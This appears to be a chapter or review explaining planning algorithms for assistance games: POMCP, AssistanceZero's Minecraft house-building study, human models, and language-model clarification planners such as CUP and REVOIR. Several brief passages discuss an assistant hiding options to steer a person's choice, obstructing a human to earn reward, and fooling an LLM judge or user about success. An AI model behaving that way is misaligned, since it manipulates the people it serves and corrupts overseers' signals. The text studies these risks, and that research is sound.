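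In this model, the human becomes more careless about a choice when she learns that it matters little. Real people may not behave like this, but a planner that uses the model will still hide the manual, and it will do so more reliably if it searches more thoroughly.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1, one visible to the person and the other potentially visible to the assistant. The assistant can hide products before she chooses. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the reward. As it gained more private information, it became worthwhile to hide more products. When the person chose almost at random, the best plan was to hide four products and so make the choice for her.

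A designer can still use POMCP in such games by fixing the human model and including the person's past observations in the hidden state. The result then depends heavily on how rational the designer assumes the person is. Suppose the assistant can see its number for two of the five products. Hiding all but the most promising product gives the person about 1.21 on average, compared with 1.00 if she chooses at random from all five. But if she sees all five and carefully picks the one with the highest visible number, she gets about 1.33. An assistant that wrongly assumes she chooses at random will expect hiding four products to raise her average by 0.21, when it actually lowers it by 0.12.

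## Can tree search cope with more goals than can be listed?

Nearly all the planners for assistance games described so far store something for each goal, such as a probability, an entry in an alpha-vector or an average return. Even the quick test in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* has to consider the goals one at a time. This works for four recipes or 50 files. But many goals consist of parts that can vary independently, so the number of possible goals grows exponentially with the number of parts. Ten yes-or-no preferences give 1,024 possible goals, and 100 give about 10³⁰.

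Ordinary POMCP doesn't need a full list of goals, because it keeps only a sample of them as particles. But the sample runs out quickly. If a person reveals one yes-or-no preference at a time, each one rules out about half of the particles, so a planner that starts with a million has about one left after 20 preferences.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues replaced the list of possible goals with a neural network that predicts each part of the goal separately. They report that most earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, while their house-building game in Minecraft has more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

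### The building game

The game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. The reward parameter θ is the complete plan of the house, which only the human can see. At each step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing.

The reward is the amount by which their actions reduce the distance to the goal,

R = d(x, θ) − d(x′, θ),

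where d is the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to finish the house. A correct action therefore earns 1 and a mistake costs 1. The houses come from a dataset of buildings that people made in Minecraft, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some of them aside for testing.

Some jobs require little knowledge of the plan. Once the human has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing what the roof will look like. Adding decorations requires knowing much more of the plan. The assistant cannot ask questions, so it has to learn about the house from what the human builds and breaks.

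### A search that never draws a goal

With the human model fixed, the game is an assistance POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. It uses a recurrent network, which reads the history h one step at a time and carries a memory forward. The network has four sets of outputs, called heads:

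- The policy head gives a probability π(a_R | h) for each assistant action.
- The value head gives V(h), an estimate of the discounted return from here on.
- The goal head gives p(θ | h), a prediction of the house.
- The human action head gives p(a_H | h), a prediction of what the human will do next.

AlphaZero has only the first two. It can calculate the result of any move from the rules of the game, but an assistant can't, because the human's action and the reward both depend on θ. The other two heads fill this gap. A simulation works as follows:

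1. At history h, choose the assistant action that maximises Q(h, a_R) + c π(a_R | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a_R)). This is the PUCT formula, where Q is the average return so far, the Ns are visit counts and c is a constant.
2. Draw a human action a_H from the human action head.
3. Apply both actions to the visible world, which follows known rules, and add the result to the history to get h′.
4. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted houses: R̂ = Σ p(θ | h′) R(x, a_H, a_R; θ), where the sum is over θ.
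5. Repeat until the simulation reaches a new history. Run the network there and use V in place of a rollout.
6. Go back up the tree and update the averages with the estimated rewards and the final V.

The policy head makes more than 20,000 actions manageable. AssistanceZero runs only 100 simulations per move in training, and it doesn't try every valid action first, as UCB1 would. Suppose a node has had 100 visits and c is 1, the value Laidlaw and colleagues used. An untried action gets a bonus of 1 if the policy head gives it a probability of 10%, and 0.001 if the probability is 0.01%. The search rescales the returns at each node to lie between 0 and 1, so it may well try an action with the larger bonus and will almost certainly ignore one with the smaller. The search also chooses each action in two stages, first the kind of action and then the cell and block type.

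POMCP draws a goal at the root of every simulation, while AssistanceZero uses no particular goal at any point. If its predictions are exact, however, this makes no difference to the values it estimates. The probability of a human action, given only the history, is

Pr(a_H | h) = Σ b(θ) π_H(a_H | x, θ),

with the sum over θ. Drawing a goal from the belief and then an action for that goal produces each action with exactly this probability, and the human action head predicts the same probability directly. Averaging the reward over p(θ | h′) then gives the result that POMCP would approach after many visits to the node.

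POMCP samples hidden states so that it doesn't need a program that samples the next observation from the history alone. AssistanceZero learns such a program from data, so its planner can't run out of particles. Its reward estimates are also less noisy, because each one averages over all the predicted houses. But the learned network makes the same errors in every simulation, so running more simulations doesn't reduce them.

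The heads' predictions may also contradict each other. If a cell has a 50% chance of being stone, then its chances after each possible human action, weighted by the probabilities of those actions, must average 50%. Bayes' rule guarantees this for an exact belief, but separately trained heads may not satisfy it. If the goal head became more confident regardless of which action was simulated, the search would overestimate how much the assistant could learn by waiting.

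### One block at a time

The goal head outputs a probability for each block type in each cell, which takes 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 numbers instead of one for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The predicted probability of a whole house is the product of the probabilities for its cells, as if the cells were independent.

In real houses, the blocks are correlated. Suppose a wall of 20 blocks is equally likely to be all stone or all wood. The goal head can only assign each block a probability of one half of being stone. Multiplying these predictions gives an all-stone wall a probability of about one in a million, and nearly all the rest goes to mixed walls that nobody would build.

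This does little harm because the reward adds up over cells. The expected reward for placing a stone block depends only on the probability that the cell should be stone, which the goal head can predict correctly. If the players earned a reward only for a perfect wall, the same predictions would be useless. The planner would calculate a one-in-a-million chance of success for an all-stone wall, which would actually succeed half the time.

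The assistant can still learn about the whole wall from a single block, because each cell's prediction depends on the entire history. After the human places one stone block, the network can raise the probability of stone in the other 19 cells at once. But the goal head can't represent how the cells depend on each other at a given moment.

The reward also splits into a part for the human's action and a part for the assistant's, which Laidlaw and colleagues use to make their estimates less noisy. The human knows the plan, so her action is evidence about θ, and the planner has to score it with the updated prediction p(θ | h′). The assistant chooses its action from the history alone, so that action reveals nothing new about the house. The planner can score it with the earlier prediction p(θ | h), which doesn't depend on which human action the simulation drew.

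### Training the network

The assistant plays many games with the human model and chooses its actions by search. After each batch of play, training adjusts the network to reduce the average over time steps of

λ₁ KL(π_MCTS ‖ π) + λ₂ (V − G)² − λ₃ log p(θ | h) + λ₄ KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ)) − λ₅ log p(a_H | h).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the λs are weights. The five terms do the following:

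- The first moves the policy head towards the actions that the search chose.
- The second moves the value head towards G, the discounted return that the players went on to earn.
- The third rewards the goal head for giving the true house a high probability.
- The fourth penalises the goal head for moving far from p_old, its prediction when the game took place.
- The fifth rewards the human action head for predicting what the human model did.

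The logarithm in the third term pushes the goal head towards the correct belief. If a cell turns out to be stone in 70% of the games with a certain history, the average penalty is smallest when the network predicts 70%. With enough data and a large enough network, the predictions would match the result of Bayes' rule, although the algorithm never applies it. The prior is the collection of training houses, and the likelihood comes from the human model. If either is unrealistic, the learned belief will be too.

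Laidlaw and colleagues added the fourth term because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. Without this term, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25% to 18% in a small test. Without the network's memory, the share fell to about zero.

Training takes a lot of computation. The assistant played in 256 copies of the game at once, for 64 steps in each of 500 rounds. That is about 8.2 million steps and, at 100 simulations per step, more than 800 million simulations.

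### Results with a simulated human

The main comparison is with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning method that does not use search. PPO makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than expected. Each assistant helped the same human model, a network trained to imitate people, in 1,000 games with houses that were not used in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
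|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the human finished more of the house with 21% fewer actions. PPO could build a house when it knew the plan, so its difficulty came from having to infer the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the reward was too noisy for PPO, because it depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about a block is often wrong. Early in training, the assistant mostly learns that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so it does almost nothing.

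The best PPO variant received a reward only for its own blocks, plus a temporary bonus for choosing the right block type. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's own blocks could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the human from building in order to place the blocks itself. They also tried training PPO to predict the house, as AssistanceZero does. This lowered the best variant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%, so AssistanceZero's advantage doesn't come only from having the true plan as an extra training signal.

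AssistanceZero used more resources than PPO. It trained for 8.2 million steps, compared with about 4.9 million for PPO, and ran 100 simulations at each step. Still, PPO's results are so close to zero that longer training seems unlikely to make it match AssistanceZero.

The last row of the table shows that, once training was over, choosing actions directly from the policy head worked just as well as searching. The measured benefit of tree search therefore lies in training, where it supplied better actions for the network to imitate. BETS had shown a similar pattern on some ordinary POMDPs. However, the AssistanceZero tests used only 20 simulations per move, about as many as an older graphics card could run in real time, so a much longer search might have helped. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not train the same network without search, which would have measured the search's contribution directly.

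### A more realistic human model

An assistant trained this way learns to help whichever human model the simulator uses. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several human models using 18 recorded games in which five people built houses. In half of the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan.

Two of the models used reinforcement learning to build the house as efficiently as possible, with some randomness. Others used behaviour cloning, learning from examples to predict a person's next action. The third kind, piKL, combines imitation with planning. It runs a tree search that is given the plan of the house, and uses the cloned model's probabilities as the policy in the PUCT formula. The larger the constant c in that formula, the more the search favours what people usually do over what earns the most reward.

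The table shows the best model of each data-based type. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions when they build alone, so lower is better. The other columns show how much of a house the model finishes by itself.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
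| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

If the paper used natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.98 means that the model typically gave a person's actual next action a probability of about 14%. For the PPO model, the figure is about five in a million. Models that assume efficient behaviour predict people very badly in this game. The cloned model predicts single actions best but builds too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate and lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. Adding a search corrects the slow building with little loss of accuracy.

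How much of a house piKL built in the first three minutes depended on c. It built 39% with c = 10, 26% with c = 30 (the value Laidlaw and colleagues chose) and 21% with c = 50, compared with 25% for people.

They also trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the other human models. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the PPO and AlphaZero models the worst. The concern about fixed human models therefore extends to a much larger game, since an assistant that expects near-perfect efficiency learns to help someone more efficient than real people are.

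When piKL plans, it assumes that the other player will do nothing. The modelled human therefore doesn't plan her actions to teach the assistant, although the cloned part may copy any teaching in the recordings. The kitchen experiments suggested that this is the safer assumption when a designer doesn't know how people will behave.

### Imitation, search and real players

Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate good responses. Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft version of this process. They generated 10,000 games with the cloned human model and trained a network to predict the builder's next action without seeing the plans. They then fine-tuned the network on the recordings of the experienced helper, choosing the best of 540 combinations of training settings.

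With the piKL human, the fine-tuned assistant built 2.9% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 241. An assistant trained by AssistanceZero with the same human built 26% and reduced them to 179. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine games with a helper to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise for millions of steps. The result shows that simulated practice can work better than fine-tuning when demonstrations are scarce, but a fine-tuned assistant with thousands of demonstrations might have done much better.

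The human study had 16 participants. Each built one house five times, first alone for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human who couldn't see the plan. The order varied so that practice would not favour one condition, and participants didn't know which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average helpfulness (90% confidence interval) |
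|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). How it responded to correction impressed several of them. If it built the walls too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest. Nobody programmed this behaviour, but in the training games, a human breaking a block is strong evidence that similar blocks are wrong too.

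Sixteen people are enough to establish the large difference between the two AI assistants. The study is better evidence than Malik and colleagues' pilot because participants didn't know which assistant was which. However, it covers only one game, in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to see.

### What the building game makes easy

Training needs a goal that a program can score exactly. The program has the plan of every training house, so it can reward each correct block immediately and supply the correct answer for the goal head's predictions. Few everyday tasks have such a plan. The rules of the world are also known, and the test houses come from the same dataset as the training houses.

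The solution is a best response to a fixed human model. Malik and colleagues' adapted solvers search for joint plans instead, but they need a value for each goal, so they can't be used on a game of this size.

The experiments also don't compare assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chat assistants after fine-tuning. In RLHF, people compare responses, and training favours the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that the method doesn't transfer easily to Minecraft, because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a judge can't easily say whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up. That is a fair reason to leave out the comparison, but without it the experiments don't show whether assistance games would produce better assistants than RLHF.

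### A proposal for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train a language model with an assistance game instead of RLHF:

1. Treat each message as an action, and the conversation so far as the visible state.
2. Collect a large set of written task descriptions, and draw one as the hidden goal θ for each conversation.
3. Prompt a language model to play a person with that task, perhaps after training it on real conversations.
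4. When the simulated person ends the conversation, have another language model read the task description and judge whether the assistant completed the task.
5. Train the assistant to do well over whole conversations.

They expect this approach to encourage useful questions and discourage deception. RLHF usually rewards a single response, which discourages questions because a question doesn't complete the task. If the reward comes at the end of the conversation, asking a question can lead to a higher reward. In RLHF, an assistant can also gain by convincing a person that it has succeeded when it hasn't. Here, fooling the simulated person would earn no reward, because the judge knows the real task. For programming tasks, hidden tests could replace the judge, which would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs that the person hasn't noticed.

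The second argument depends on the judge's accuracy. An assistant that can't gain by fooling the person may still gain by fooling the judge, which is another language model, and training would favour whatever the judge wrongly accepts. As in Carey's sign-error example, uncertainty about the goal doesn't protect against a fault in how the program calculates the reward.

The proposal doesn't specify a planning algorithm, and AssistanceZero's algorithm would need major changes. A written task has no fixed grid of cells, so the goal head would need a different kind of output. The reward also may not be a sum of rewards for separate parts of the task. A program with one serious bug can fail every test, much like the wall that earns a reward only when it is perfect.

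### Tree search in conversation

*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies tree search directly to conversations, without training. Its assistant has five turns to find the product or film a person has in mind among 300 candidates. The planner, CUP, starts with a belief based on how closely each candidate's description matches the conversation so far. At each turn, a language model proposes multiple-choice questions about features such as price or genre, and a tree search decides whether to ask one of them or recommend a candidate.

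The task is just about feasible. A question with four equally likely answers leaves a quarter of the candidates, so four such questions would reduce 300 candidates to about one and leave a turn for the recommendation. Real features rarely divide the candidates this evenly, so planning several questions together helps.

CUP uses the PUCT formula, but it takes its action probabilities from the expected information gain instead of a trained network. The expected information gain is the average amount by which an answer would reduce the entropy of the belief. Inside the search, a simple program answers each question by looking up the candidates' features, so simulations need no calls to the language model. The table gives success rates in percent with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. MISQ-HF, another planner that takes uncertainty into account, was the strongest competitor.

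| | Beauty | Fashion | Home | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 53.4 | 50.6 | 57.3 | 52.0 |
| Information gain, one step ahead | 65.2 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| Tree search without information gain | 72.7 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 81.6 |
| CUP | 82.1 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 89.8 |
| MISQ-HF | 63.2 | 56.4 | 69.9 | 67.4 |

Looking further ahead helped more than information gain alone, and combining the two worked best. With beauty products, success rose from 72.9% with 10 simulations per turn to 82.1% with 50 and 84.3% with 100. Search during use is valuable here because CUP has no trained policy that could already contain the results of the search. The search took four to ten seconds per turn in the two domains where Ling and colleagues measured it.

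CUP also adds 0.2 times the information gain to the planner's reward and subtracts 0.1 for each turn. With natural logarithms, a question that splits the candidates in half has an information gain of 0.69. This adds 0.14 to the reward, more than the 0.1 penalty, even if the answer doesn't change the recommendation. The information bonus does little harm when the only task is to identify one item, but in a broader task it could lead to pointless questions.

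CUP doesn't solve the problem of unlisted goals, since it stores a probability for each of its 300 candidate goals. The simulated users were also unusually cooperative. They were language models whose prompts contained the correct answer to each question, so the experiments provide little evidence about people who are vague, mistaken or undecided. Ling and colleagues suggest replacing the list with goals that a language model generates, but they haven't tested this.

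### Goals in words

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) do use generated goals in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They argue that existing solvers, including POMCP, Malik and colleagues' methods and AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and actions expressed in ordinary language. In their method, REVOIR, a language model writes a few possible interpretations of a request and scores how well each fits the conversation. The interpretations serve as weighted particles, and the model can write new ones after every message, so a goal missing at first can be added later.

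REVOIR then chooses between asking a question and acting now. To evaluate a question, it simulates the person's answer, updates the particles and estimates how good the next action would be. It asks if this value, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting now, which includes what the assistant could learn from a correction. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, the right response is worth 1, and each question or correction reduces the value by 0.1. If the first response is final, acting is worth 0.5 and asking is worth 0.9. If the person can correct a mistake, acting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the assistant should act without asking.

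In a simulated household where an assistant cooked for people with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences when it had examples of other users. An assistant fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when users could correct its answers. Language models that simply reasoned before responding tended to ask fewer questions the longer they reasoned, even when asking would have helped.

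REVOIR looks only one question ahead, a limitation that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge. Like a one-step planner in Tiger, it can miss the value of two answers that are useful only together. All the users were again simulated, although the simulator differed from REVOIR's internal model of the user.

A person's goal may also change during a conversation, while θ in a CIRL game stays fixed. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) models the user's intent as a hidden state that can change at every turn, for example when someone revises a detail or switches to a different task. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) defines an "open-universe" assistance game, in which goals can appear as the conversation develops and disappear once the assistant has satisfied them. The paper concludes that classical POMDP methods don't apply, because nobody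 can write down the set of goals in advance.

Several parts of Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal now exist separately. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trains language models to play the user by summarising what each person wanted in a real conversation and teaching the model to write that person's next message. *IntentRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an assistant that asks about a hidden, fixed intent, but that assistant only clarifies research requests before another system does the work. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have combined these parts and tested the full proposal at scale, with a general assistant, a realistic model of the user and a reward for the outcome of the whole conversation.
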